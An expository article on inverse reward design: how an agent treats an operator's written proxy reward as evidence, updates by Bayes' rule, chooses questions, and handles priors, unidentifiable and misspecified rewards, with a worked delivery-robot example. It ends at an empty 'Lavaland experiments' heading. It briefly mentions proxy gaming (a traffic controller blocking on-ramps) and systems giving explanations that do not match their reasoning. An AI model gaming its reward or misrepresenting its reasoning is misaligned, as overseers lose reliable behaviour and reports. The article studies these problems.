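# Inverse reward design and queries to the operator: how an agent learns a reward function it is unsure of

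## The problem: acting for an operator whose reward function is uncertain

Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring what a person wants from a reward function that the person wrote, when that function may be faulty. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an artificial agent can reach, and the agent acts to collect the highest total. The problem is part of a larger body of work on agents that only partly know the preferences of the person they act for and can ask that person questions. Depending on the paper, this person is called a designer, a user, a human or an operator. Here, "operator" means any of these.

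The standard illustration comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises driving on grass. The robot behaves well when she tests it on such terrain. Later it meets lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function has no penalty for lava and the short route to the target crosses it, so the robot drives in. The robot planned correctly, but the reward function did not express what Alice wanted when there was lava. In a more realistic version, the reward depends on a terrain classifier that has never seen lava and gives it a meaningless label, so driving over lava earns an arbitrary reward.

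### States, policies and rewards

Most of the work models the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as $\langle S, A, T, r, H \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, where a state describes the situation at one time step (for Alice's robot, the map cell it occupies). $A$ is the set of actions, such as moving one cell north. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. $r$ is the reward function, and $H$ is the number of steps over which the agent plans.

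A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, and standard algorithms can compute it for small problems when $r$ is given. A trajectory, written $\xi$, is a sequence of states and actions that the agent could go through.

A decision problem without its reward function $r$ is a world model. In the simplest version of the problem, the agent knows the world model completely and is unsure only about $r$. It knows where every path leads and how long it takes, but not how much the operator minds what lies on the path.

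Designers usually build a reward function out of features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, such as the number of grass patches it crosses. If $\phi(\xi)$ lists the feature values of a trajectory and $w$ lists a weight for each feature, the reward is

$$r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi),$$

that is, each feature value times its weight, all added up. Forgetting about lava then amounts to leaving its weight at zero.

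The true reward, $r^*$, expresses what the operator wants. The agent sees only the proxy reward, $\tilde r$, which is what the operator wrote down. Alice would object to lava at once if asked, so the objection is part of her true reward even though she left it out of the proxy.

Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, considered the effort of writing a reward function that covers every possible circumstance prohibitive in all but very simple settings. In practice, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes, a designer specifies a proxy, trains an agent, watches it, and edits the reward by hand to remove whatever looks wrong. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give a small example of how this fails. Alice is shopping for flights, and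 would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first penalises price alone, and her software picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight, which is the best one on the list. She considers the job done, because the software never wrongly picked an overnight flight during her tests and so she didn't notice that she had left out a penalty for them. On the next list, it buys an overnight flight.

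A proxy reward can also fail when the designer hasn't forgotten any feature. For example, a traffic controller rewarded for the mean velocity of the cars, as a stand-in for smooth flow, may earn a high reward by having vehicles block the highway on-ramps.

### A delivery robot with three candidate rewards

A simplified version of the lava example can be worked through by hand. A delivery robot has to reach a target. In training, it can take a dirt path or a grass shortcut. It is then deployed somewhere else, where it can cross lava or take a longer route around it. The robot considers three candidate rewards possible. Under candidate A the operator dislikes grass, under B she dislikes grass and lava, and under C she minds neither.

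| Route | Steps | Grass patches | Lava patches | Reward under A | Under B | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: dirt path | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Training: grass shortcut | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Deployment: across the lava | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | −20 | 10 |
| Deployment: the way round | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

One set of weights that produces these totals gives 12 for reaching the target and −1 for each step. Grass has weight −4 under A and B and 0 under C, and lava has weight −30 under B and 0 under A and C. For instance, crossing the lava under B totals $12 - 2 - 30 = -20$.

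Suppose the operator, like Alice, writes a penalty for grass but none for lava. Her proxy is then the same as A. A robot that takes the proxy literally compares 10 points for crossing with 6 for going round, and crosses. If B is the true reward function, crossing leaves her 26 points worse off than going round would have.

### The knowledge state and Bayes' rule

The agent can consider all three columns of the table and assign a probability to each, instead of taking the proxy literally. Cohn, Durfee and Singh use the term "knowledge state" for such a probability distribution, $\psi$, over a finite set of reward functions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017) use the same set-up in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* and state an assumption behind it, that the true reward function is in the set. The delivery robot's starting distribution, called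 the prior, assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of A, B and C.

Evidence changes the knowledge state through Bayes' rule. In words: take each candidate's current probability, multiply it by the probability that the operator would have said or done what she did if that candidate were her true reward, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. In symbols, for an observation $o$ and a set of candidates $\mathcal{R}$,

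$$\psi'(r) = \frac{P(o \mid r)\,\psi(r)}{\sum_{r' \in \mathcal{R}} P(o \mid r')\,\psi(r')}.$$

The term $P(o \mid r)$ is the response model, a small theory of how the operator behaves that somebody has to supply. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) uses a simple one for yes-or-no questions, in which the person gives the wrong answer with some fixed probability.

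Suppose that probability is one in ten, and the robot asks whether it should keep off lava. Under B the operator says yes with probability 0.9, and under A or C with probability 0.1. If she says yes, the three products are in the ratio 1 : 9 : 1, so the knowledge state moves from a third each to about 9% for A, 82% for B and 9% for C. If she says no, the ratio is 9 : 1 : 9 and B drops to about 5%. The robot starts from these new probabilities when it receives its next piece of evidence. If the operator actually answers such questions at random, her yes carried no information, and the robot's 82% is a mistake that it can't detect on its own.

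Bayes' rule also explains why the lava problem is hard to train away. It leaves the ratio between two candidates' probabilities unchanged whenever the response model makes the observation equally likely under both. A and B agree on both training routes, so if the operator's behaviour in training depends only on how good those routes are, nothing she does there can change the relative probability of A and B. Her behaviour can count against C, which prefers the grass shortcut. As C becomes less likely, A and B each rise equally from 1/3 towards 1/2. A robot that tracks this will arrive at the lava field fairly sure that the operator dislikes grass but rightly unsure whether she minds lava, because A and B are still equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' central point is that the shape of the agent's uncertainty should depend on the environment for which the operator designed the reward.

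### The cycle

An agent built along these lines works through a cycle.

1. It starts from a set of candidate rewards and a prior over them.
2. It reads the evidence already at hand (a written reward function, comparisons between behaviours, demonstrations) and updates the knowledge state.
3. It plans a policy that makes sense given what is still uncertain.
4. It works out whether any question is worth the operator's time, and if so which one.
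5. It updates on the answer, or on a correction that the operator volunteers, and plans again.
6. Its developers test it in situations that the operator did not have in mind, and with operators who do not behave as the response model assumes.

Steps three to five repeat. They are hard to separate because the value of a question depends on what the agent would do differently after each possible answer. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, points out that when planning takes a lot of computation, choosing a question does too, since the agent has to plan for every answer it might get. Many of the methods in the field are ways to avoid this computation.

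### Where the approach comes from

The oldest part is preference elicitation, the branch of decision theory that studies how to find out what people want. Its classic method is the standard gamble, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. A medical version asks a patient whether they would take a drug that cures a condition with probability $p$ and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer varies $p$ until the patient's answer changes, and that value of $p$ measures how bad the condition is to that patient. The method is slow and unpleasant, and people contradict themselves. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) dealt with decisions about prenatal testing, which had more than 70 distinct outcomes even without the impossible and very unlikely ones, too many for any patient to sit through a full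 series of gambles for each.

They treated the utility function (the decision theorist's counterpart of a reward function) as a random variable instead of trying to determine it completely. Its prior could be estimated from the recorded preferences of earlier patients. Their program computes the best strategy under the current distribution and stops if the expected loss from stopping is small enough. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, a measure taken from Ronald Howard's 1966 work, and updates on the reply. This procedure already contains much of the cycle described above. Boutilier added noisy answers and a penalty for each question, and pointed out a weakness in choosing questions one at a time. If no single answer could change the decision but two together could, a program that plans only one question ahead will never ask the first.

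In these settings the system interviewed a user, then advised on a decision or made it for them. A group at the University of Michigan studied an agent that acts in the world while its operator is busy with something else. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) has an agent such as a robotic vehicle weigh the expected gain from asking for help against the burden of interrupting the operator. Most of the group's later papers vary what the agent can ask and when the reply comes. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) lets the agent ask which action the operator would prefer in a present or future state. Their 2012 paper on delayed responses examines what the agent should do while it waits. Zhang, Durfee and Singh then had the agent ask the operator to choose between whole policies or short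 trajectories and later, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, ask which parts of its surroundings it may change.

Inverse reward design, developed at Berkeley in 2017, treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the true reward. Earlier methods learned from demonstrations, comparisons and control signals, but took any reward function the operator supplied as the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked which true rewards would have led a reasonably competent designer to write the proxy reward they wrote for that training environment. Their robot then avoided lava by planning cautiously. They acknowledged that a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, and expected follow-up questions to the designer to remedy this. A year later, Mindermann and colleagues built a system in which the agent asks such questions by choosing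 small sets of reward functions for the designer to pick from.

The problem has returned with language-model assistants, because requests in ordinary language leave out even more than reward functions do. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces part of the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its replies. Training for highly rated single replies gives the model no reason to stay uncertain about what the user wants, and it discourages clarifying questions. The paper proposes using the assistance game instead, a formal model from 2016 in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the start.

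Several systems from 2026 focus on asking questions. *CLAIM* (2026) selects the clarifying question that most reduces uncertainty among a set of candidate answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the older tradition. Its assistant keeps a short list of weighted guesses about the user's intent, written in plain language, and asks a question only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. On a household planning benchmark with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The weights only approximate Bayes' rule, because they come from a language model's scores for how well each guess fits the conversation. The assistant uses these scores instead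 of the probabilities that language models assign to text, which shift with typos and length.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) instead trained the model to ask questions. They took detailed image descriptions, hid some of the details, and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped users match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. They start from the same value-of-information formula as the decision theorists, but their assistant's estimate of what the user wants is implicit in the network, so there is no list of candidates with probabilities that an operator could inspect.

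## Choosing the candidate rewards and the prior

Before an agent can learn what the operator wants, its builder has to decide which reward functions the agent will consider and how probable each one is at the start. Evidence only shifts probability among these candidates, so the agent cannot learn a reward function that the builder left out.

### Lists, weights and richer classes

The simplest candidate set is a finite list, like A, B and C for the delivery robot. An update then takes one multiplication per candidate and a rescaling, and the probabilities are exact. Mindermann and colleagues used a list of a million candidates for most of their experiments, to compare questions without the random error that approximate methods add. Each candidate was a set of weights on 20 features, drawn at random between −9 and 9. Even a million candidates leave large gaps, because 20 features with only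 three settings each (bad, neutral, good) already allow about 3.5 billion combinations. The operator's actual trade-offs will therefore usually fall between the candidates on the list.

Alternatively, the weights in $r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$ can take any value, which covers every trade-off between the features. Linear rewards also make averaging easy. If each of the delivery robot's three candidates has probability 1/3, the mean weight is −8/3 for grass and −10 for lava. With these mean weights, crossing the lava scores $12 - 2 - 10 = 0$, which equals the average of its scores under the three candidates (10, −20 and 10). A robot that maximizes average reward can therefore plan once, with the mean weights, however many candidates it has. Mindermann and colleagues point out that this works only because all the candidates use the same features.

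Linear rewards can't express anything that depends on a combination of features. For example, they can't subtract 4 points for grass only when it is wet, unless the builder adds wet grass as a feature. Adding the square of every feature and the product of every pair turns 20 weights into 230. The reward is still linear in this longer list, so averaging still works, but the agent has over ten times as many weights to learn.

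A builder can also do without a list of features. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. It usually assumes that similar options have similar values, but little else about the shape of the function. In the paper's illustration, the options are numbers between 1 and 9, and a simulated person with a hidden utility curve compares pairs of them. After 30 comparisons, the average estimated curve gives the same preferences as the hidden one but has different heights, because error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options. This method takes more computation, because the updated distribution no longer has a simple form and the agent has to approximate it or draw samples from it. Neural networks can represent a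 wider range of functions, but tracking uncertainty over their weights is itself a research problem.

### Samples in place of a full distribution

When the weights are continuous, the agent can't store a probability for every possible weight vector, and the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule becomes an integral over all possible weights. The agent usually represents its knowledge state with a set of sampled weight vectors, called particles. If 300 of 1,000 particles have a lava weight below −10, the agent estimates a 30% probability that the operator dislikes lava that much.

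A common way to draw the particles is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. In its simplest form, it starts from some weight vector and proposes a small random change. It then multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence, for the old vector and for the new one. If the new product is higher, the algorithm moves there. If it is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products, and otherwise stays put. In the long run it visits each region in proportion to that region's probability. Only the ratio matters, so the troublesome integral cancels. (Some response models contain a second integral that doesn't cancel, and the one for written reward functions is among them.)

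Particles represent rare combinations badly. Suppose the operator has a 5% chance of strongly disliking each of two unfamiliar terrains, independently. A hundred particles will almost certainly include one in which she dislikes the first terrain, but the chance that they include one in which she dislikes both is only about 22%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw a similar problem with a robot that planned for the worst reward in its sample. The robot avoided lava much more reliably when it chose the worst particle separately at each step. They suspected that this was because of the sampling, since a single particle no longer had to give every terrain a low reward at once.

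### Where the prior comes from

Many experiments give every candidate the same probability. What this implies about the operator depends on which candidates the builder listed, so an equal prior is not neutral. In the delivery robot's list, only B penalises lava, so an equal prior implies a one-in-three chance that the operator minds it. If the builder added a fourth candidate, under which she minds lava but not grass, the chance would rise to one in two, even though no one had learned anything about her.

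Records of other people are a better source where they exist, as with the earlier patients in Chajewska, Koller and Parr's work on prenatal testing. The operator's past demonstrations are another source, but people demonstrate some things carelessly. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee might keep it well away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. A standard update would treat both distances as equally deliberate.

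Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, build a prior that allows for this. Their method sorts the features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones. A test based on the variation in the demonstrations identifies the features that the teacher neglected, and a language model given a description of the task estimates which features are irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple on the table. The prior keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, is flat for the neglected ones, and is concentrated near zero for the irrelevant ones. The robot then asks the person to choose between pairs of trajectories.

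In simulation, averaged over 20 settings, this prior beat the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one kitchen task. A version that only corrected for irrelevant features did less well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from throwing out misleading evidence about the neglected features. A study with 12 people also found a clear improvement, but the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting. When the method had to sort the features itself in simulation, it sometimes marked a well-taught feature as neglected, so it discarded good information and started out worse than it needed to.

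The prior matters most where the agent will never get evidence. The delivery robot expects $10 - 30p$ points from crossing the lava, where $p$ is the probability of B, and 6 points from going round, so crossing is better on average if $p$ is below about 13%. Suppose training has ruled out C. If the builder's prior made A more than 6.5 times as probable as B, a robot that maximises its average reward will cross, and no further training on dirt and grass can change that.

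### Rewards that the evidence cannot separate

A and B are an example of partial identifiability, in which several reward functions fit a given kind of evidence equally well, even if the evidence is unlimited. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this comes from the model, not from a weakness in any particular algorithm.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) set out when this is a problem. They write $f(R)$ for the evidence that a reward function $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ for the result that somebody wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity does no harm if any two rewards that would produce the same evidence also give the same result, so that $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$ whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. A and B satisfy this condition as long as the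 robot stays in the training area, because the dirt path is the best choice there under both. At the lava they don't, because crossing scores 10 and going round scores 6 under A, while crossing scores −20 and going round scores 6 under B.

Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless for planning. Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. For example, the robot might earn a point for each cell it moves towards the target and lose one for each cell it moves away. The additions cancel along a trajectory, except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. The lava problem involves a different kind of ambiguity, about the reward in situations that never occur in the evidence. *Fast Rates for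 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed environment and a standard model of a slightly noisy expert, demonstrations leave exactly these two kinds of ambiguity in the reward.

Comparisons can reveal more. In the usual response model, the operator makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, so with unlimited data her error rate reveals how far apart their values are. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour then determine the reward of every possible move. Error-free comparisons reveal only the ordering, so on this model an operator who makes mistakes is more informative than one who doesn't. The result requires that her errors follow the assumed formula exactly and that the stretches include the moves in question. The operator could distinguish A from B by comparing a route across lava with one around it, even if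 both routes were imaginary, but not by comparing any number of routes over dirt and grass.

Deployment can also differ from training in where the same action leads. Suppose a slippery paving stone sends the robot onto grass half the time and onto dirt the other half. One reward subtracts 4 points when the slide ends on grass, and another subtracts 4 points when it ends on dirt. Both average −2, so they lead to the same decisions. If rain then makes every slide end on grass, the first reward subtracts 4 points each time and the second subtracts nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the probabilities of the next state change, many kinds of evidence from the old environment do not constrain the expected reward in the new one at all.

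That proof needs a very expressive set of candidates, in which the reward can depend separately on each state, action and next state. Using linear rewards with a single weight for grass rules out most of these candidates, but it assumes that grass should be penalized equally everywhere. The smaller candidate set is an advantage as long as that assumption is true. Evidence from several environments would also help. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledged that their agent can't infer the weight of a feature missing from the training environment, and hoped to have the agent design new environments for inferring such weights.

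When more evidence isn't available, the agent still has to choose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing for the worst case. They call the set of rewards consistent with the evidence the feasible set, $\mathcal{R}_\mathcal{F}$, and write $\mathcal{L}(r, x)$ for the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. Their method picks

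$$x \in \arg\min_{x'} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_\mathcal{F}} \mathcal{L}(r, x').$$

The remaining worst-case loss measures how uninformative the evidence is for the task. For the delivery robot, the feasible set is A and B, and the loss is regret. Crossing loses nothing under A and 26 points under B, while going round loses 4 points under A and nothing under B. Even without a prior, the robot can work out that it should go round if it has to pick one route, and it can report that this choice loses the operator at most 4 points.

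This proposal applies to any kind of evidence and any use of the reward, but Rob-ReL, the algorithm that Lazzati and Metelli analyse, only estimates how much better one given policy is than another. They prove that, with high probability, its error is at most the unavoidable worst-case loss plus a small amount $\epsilon$, and that the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and with $1/\epsilon$. The proof assumes that some reward satisfies all the evidence with some margin.

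In one example, a simulated person, Alice, preferred one policy to another by 0.39 points, and six pieces of feedback narrowed the possible values of this difference to between −0.62 and 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The example also shows that a worst-case guarantee can be weak, since the range includes zero and so doesn't settle which policy Alice prefers.

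### When the true reward is not among the candidates

All of this assumes that the true reward is in the candidate set. If it isn't, the posterior probabilities won't show it, because Bayes' rule rescales them to sum to one however badly every candidate fits.

Suppose the operator minds grass only when it is wet, which none of the three candidates can express. The robot asks on ten different days whether it should keep off the grass, and still assumes that one answer in ten is wrong. She says no on the seven dry days and yes on the three wet days. Each no multiplies the odds of C against A by nine and each yes divides them by nine, so the final odds are $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1. The robot is now 99.97% sure that she never minds grass. If C were true, three or more wrong answers out of ten would happen only about 7% of the time. This hints at a problem with the robot's assumptions, but the 99.97%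 doesn't reflect it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the builder chooses features poorly. If the robot's features were the red, green and blue values of each map cell, probably no linear reward would represent what Alice wants. In their maps, grass is green, lava is red and the target is yellow, and pure yellow on a screen is full red plus full green. A linear reward without a constant term must therefore give the target the value of lava plus the value of grass. If it penalises both, it also penalises the target.

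Mindermann and colleagues tested this kind of error in simulation. Their simulated operator had a quadratic true reward, with hundreds of terms for combinations of features, and answered questions about simple linear rewards. An agent with quadratic candidates learned from her answers and did well in new environments. An agent that wrongly assumed a linear reward ended up with low entropy, meaning that it had concentrated its probability on a few candidates, but it still had high regret. Low entropy shows only that the agent has chosen among its candidates, so an agent that stops asking questions once its entropy is low would stop too early here.

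Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, trace the problem to agents inferring which candidate is correct without checking whether any of them is. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her. None of the arm's candidates takes distance from people into account, so it attributes the push to some other feature and learns a preference that she doesn't have. Their method estimates how relevant each correction is to the robot's candidates and learns less from corrections that fit badly. In a user study, this reduced the unintended learning. The method doesn't supply the missing feature, so somebody still has to notice that the robot needs one.

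A builder could avoid some of these failures by starting with a much richer set of candidate rewards. But more candidates will fit the same evidence, and the agent will need more of the operator's time to tell them apart.

### Whether there is a single true reward

A more basic objection is that there may be no true reward function to find. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale, so if Berlin is right, no reward function can represent a person's values completely. Spizzirri also points out that an agent with a probability distribution over reward functions can be unsure which one the operator has, but not whether she has one at all.

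Benavoli and colleagues show how this can mislead an agent about a reasonable operator. Suppose she cares about speed and about the lawn, and has no fixed exchange rate between them. A grass shortcut is 5 points better for speed and 7 points worse for the lawn. Each time the robot makes her choose, she settles on a weight for speed that averages 0.6 but varies by about 0.1. She takes the shortcut whenever the weight is above 7/12, which is about 57% of the time. A robot that assumes a single reward function would conclude that she often makes mistakes. Yet she would always choose a route that was better on both counts. Benavoli and colleagues think current methods for training language models on human preferences have this flaw, because the methods usually force people to pick one of two answers.

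One proposal is to let the operator say that she can't rank two options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. The robot treats one option as better than another only if it scores higher on every one of them. With this change, an earlier result on when a robot has reason to leave a decision to the operator holds again, provided she is rational.

Spizzirri argues that proposals of this kind only postpone the problem. When neither option is better on every count, the agent must still apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask the person, and asking doesn't scale to large numbers of decisions. He adds that values change, partly because of the systems themselves. A system might learn to be transparent by giving clear explanations, and later become able to give clear explanations that don't match its reasoning. The original specification doesn't distinguish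 these from accurate ones. He doesn't think retraining on newer preferences solves this, because the agent still works towards a fixed target between updates.

The best answer to Spizzirri is that a reward function can be useful without representing everything a person values. The delivery robot's reward only has to rank the routes it can take, and the operator can tell the robot if she changes her mind about the lawn. Spizzirri concedes much of this, since he thinks a fixed specification is often adequate for tools with a bounded task and outside monitoring. Even then, the reward depends on what the operator believes about the robot. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) shows that when her model of the task differs from the robot's, there may be no single reward function that produces what she expects in both models.

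A single reward function is often a reasonable model for bounded tasks like choosing routes or moving a robot arm. It is harder to justify for an assistant that takes open-ended requests, because values conflict more often and nobody can list the relevant features in advance. Learning several utilities suits those conflicts better, but it makes more work for the operator. Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot with several utilities to learn to leave more of its decisions to her, because it stays uncertain for longer.

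## Treating a written reward function as evidence: inverse reward design

The first evidence an agent gets about what its operator wants is usually the reward function she wrote. In inverse reward design, the agent treats this function as an observation and updates its knowledge state with Bayes' rule. The update requires a response model, which gives the probability that an operator with a given true reward would have written this particular proxy. Alice's robot took its written reward function literally and drove into the lava, but an agent that ignored the function and relied on its prior would make no use of what the operator got right.

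### What the method assumes about the operator

In their response model, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the operator is more likely to write a proxy that produces better behaviour in the training environment, judged by her true reward. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) explain in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that this is plausible because a designer who edits the function by trial and error stops when the agent behaves well in the environments she is looking at. The finished function therefore probably works there, but nobody has checked it anywhere else.

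On this assumption, the weights in the proxy matter only through the behaviour they lead to. The delivery robot's operator left the lava weight at zero, but any other lava weight would have produced the same route on a training map without lava, so the robot learns nothing from the zero. It does learn something from her grass weight of −4, because that weight sends it along the dirt path. But a weight of −40 would have done the same, so the robot shouldn't conclude that her true grass weight is exactly −4.

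Inverse reward design reverses an older problem that Satinder Singh and others studied, in which a designer looks for the best reward function to give an agent. If the agent plans badly, that function may differ from what the designer really wants, because it can compensate for the agent's weaknesses. In inverse reward design, the fallible party is the designer, here the operator. The agent has to infer the true reward from a set of candidate rewards, a world model of the training environment, the set of proxies the operator could have written, a model of how an agent would behave under each proxy, and the proxy she actually wrote. It therefore needs to know which environment she had in mind, and a reward function alone doesn't contain that information.

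### From a proxy to a posterior

Write $\tilde w$ for the weights in the proxy, $w^*$ for the true weights and $\tilde M$ for the training environment. The response model is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right).$$

To compute the right-hand side, we have an agent plan with the proxy in the training environment. $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible trajectory $\xi$. We score the trajectories with the true weights, take the average, multiply it by the rationality parameter $\beta$ and exponentiate. The operator writes proxies at random if $\beta$ is zero, and almost always writes one of the best if it is very high.

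The true weights are the same for every trajectory, so the agent can average the feature counts first and apply the weights afterwards. If $\tilde\phi$ stands for the average feature counts that the proxy produces in training, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_v)\,dv.$$

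Here $P(w)$ is the prior, $v$ ranges over all the proxies she could have written, and $\phi_v$ gives the average feature counts that proxy $v$ would have produced. The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ makes the probabilities of all possible proxies sum to one.

For the delivery robot, let $\beta = 1$ and suppose the operator had only two proxies to choose from, one that leads to the dirt path in training and one that leads to the grass shortcut. She chose the first.

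| | A (dislikes grass) | B (dislikes grass and lava) | C (minds neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward of the dirt path | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| True reward of the grass shortcut | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Probability that she writes the dirt proxy | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.269 |
| Prior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Posterior | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.124 |

Under A, for instance, the likelihood is $e^8/(e^8+e^5) = 0.953$, and under C it is $e^8/(e^8+e^9) = 0.269$. C loses probability because an operator who didn't mind grass would probably have written the proxy that leads to the shortcut. A and B agree on both training routes, so they stay equally probable and the lava question remains open, even though the function the operator wrote is identical to A. Trusting her more, with $\beta = 2$, lowers C further, to about 6%, but still doesn't distinguish A from B.

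### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

The dirt path is worth 8 points under every candidate, so the numerator is the same for all three, and all the information in this example comes from the normalising constant. The robot learns only by comparing the dirt path with what the operator could have had instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand each other. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red will usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

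The result therefore depends on which alternatives the robot thinks the operator had. Suppose she could have written ten proxies, and nine of them lead to the dirt path. The likelihood of the one she wrote is 0.110 under A and B and 0.085 under C, so the probability of C falls only from 33% to 28%. Nearly any proxy she could have written would have sent the robot along the dirt path, so her writing one that does is weak evidence against C.

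A realistic set of proxies is enormous or infinite, and the agent has to solve a planning problem for each one to find the behaviour it produces. With 20 features and three settings for each, that is about 3.5 billion planning problems. Sampling with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm doesn't avoid this work, because $\tilde Z(w)$ differs between candidate true rewards and so doesn't cancel. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable. The agent can reuse some of the work, because the behaviour a proxy produces doesn't depend on the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues planned once for each proxy and used the stored trajectories for every candidate. They still had to cut their million candidates to ten thousand to run the exact method.

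Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, the agent draws a limited number of proxies at random, plans for each, and sums over them. They found that adding the candidate $w$ itself to the sample helped, probably because a small random sample may contain no proxy that does well under $w$. The constant would then be too small, and $w$ would look more plausible than it should.

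The second approximation takes its constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring a reward function from demonstrations. That method assumes that a demonstrator picks each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The agent then compares the proxy's behaviour with all the trajectories that are possible in the training environment, instead of with the behaviour of all other proxies:

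$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\left(\int_\xi \exp(w^\top \phi(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}}\,P(w).$$

In this model, $\beta$ acts as a number of demonstrations. The agent solves the training environment with the proxy, records the average feature counts, and learns from them as if the operator had demonstrated this behaviour $\beta$ times. The more it trusts her as a writer of reward functions, the larger $\beta$ is. In the delivery example, $\beta = 2$ amounts to two demonstrations of the dirt path. The likelihoods become $0.953^2 = 0.907$ for A and B and $0.269^2 = 0.072$ for C, so C's probability is about 4%, compared with 6% under the original model. At $\beta = 1$ the two models agree exactly, but only because this example has one proxy for each route.

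The method assumes that the proxy reward function is evidence only about which behaviour is good in training. Under that assumption, replacing the function with demonstrations discards very little information.

Adding a constant to the features of every trajectory also leaves the posterior unchanged in both versions. Suppose the robot's depot stands on grass, so that every training route crosses one more patch. Under A and B, the dirt path is now worth 4 points and the shortcut 1 point, and the likelihood is $e^4/(e^4+e^1)$, which is still 0.953. In general, adding $\phi_0$ to the features multiplies the numerator and every term of the normalising constant by $\exp(\beta w^\top\phi_0)$, which cancels. The agent's behaviour doesn't change either, because every trajectory gains or loses the same amount of reward. This is useful because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. It also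 means that a candidate doesn't become more probable just by giving every trajectory a high reward.

### The Lavaland experiments

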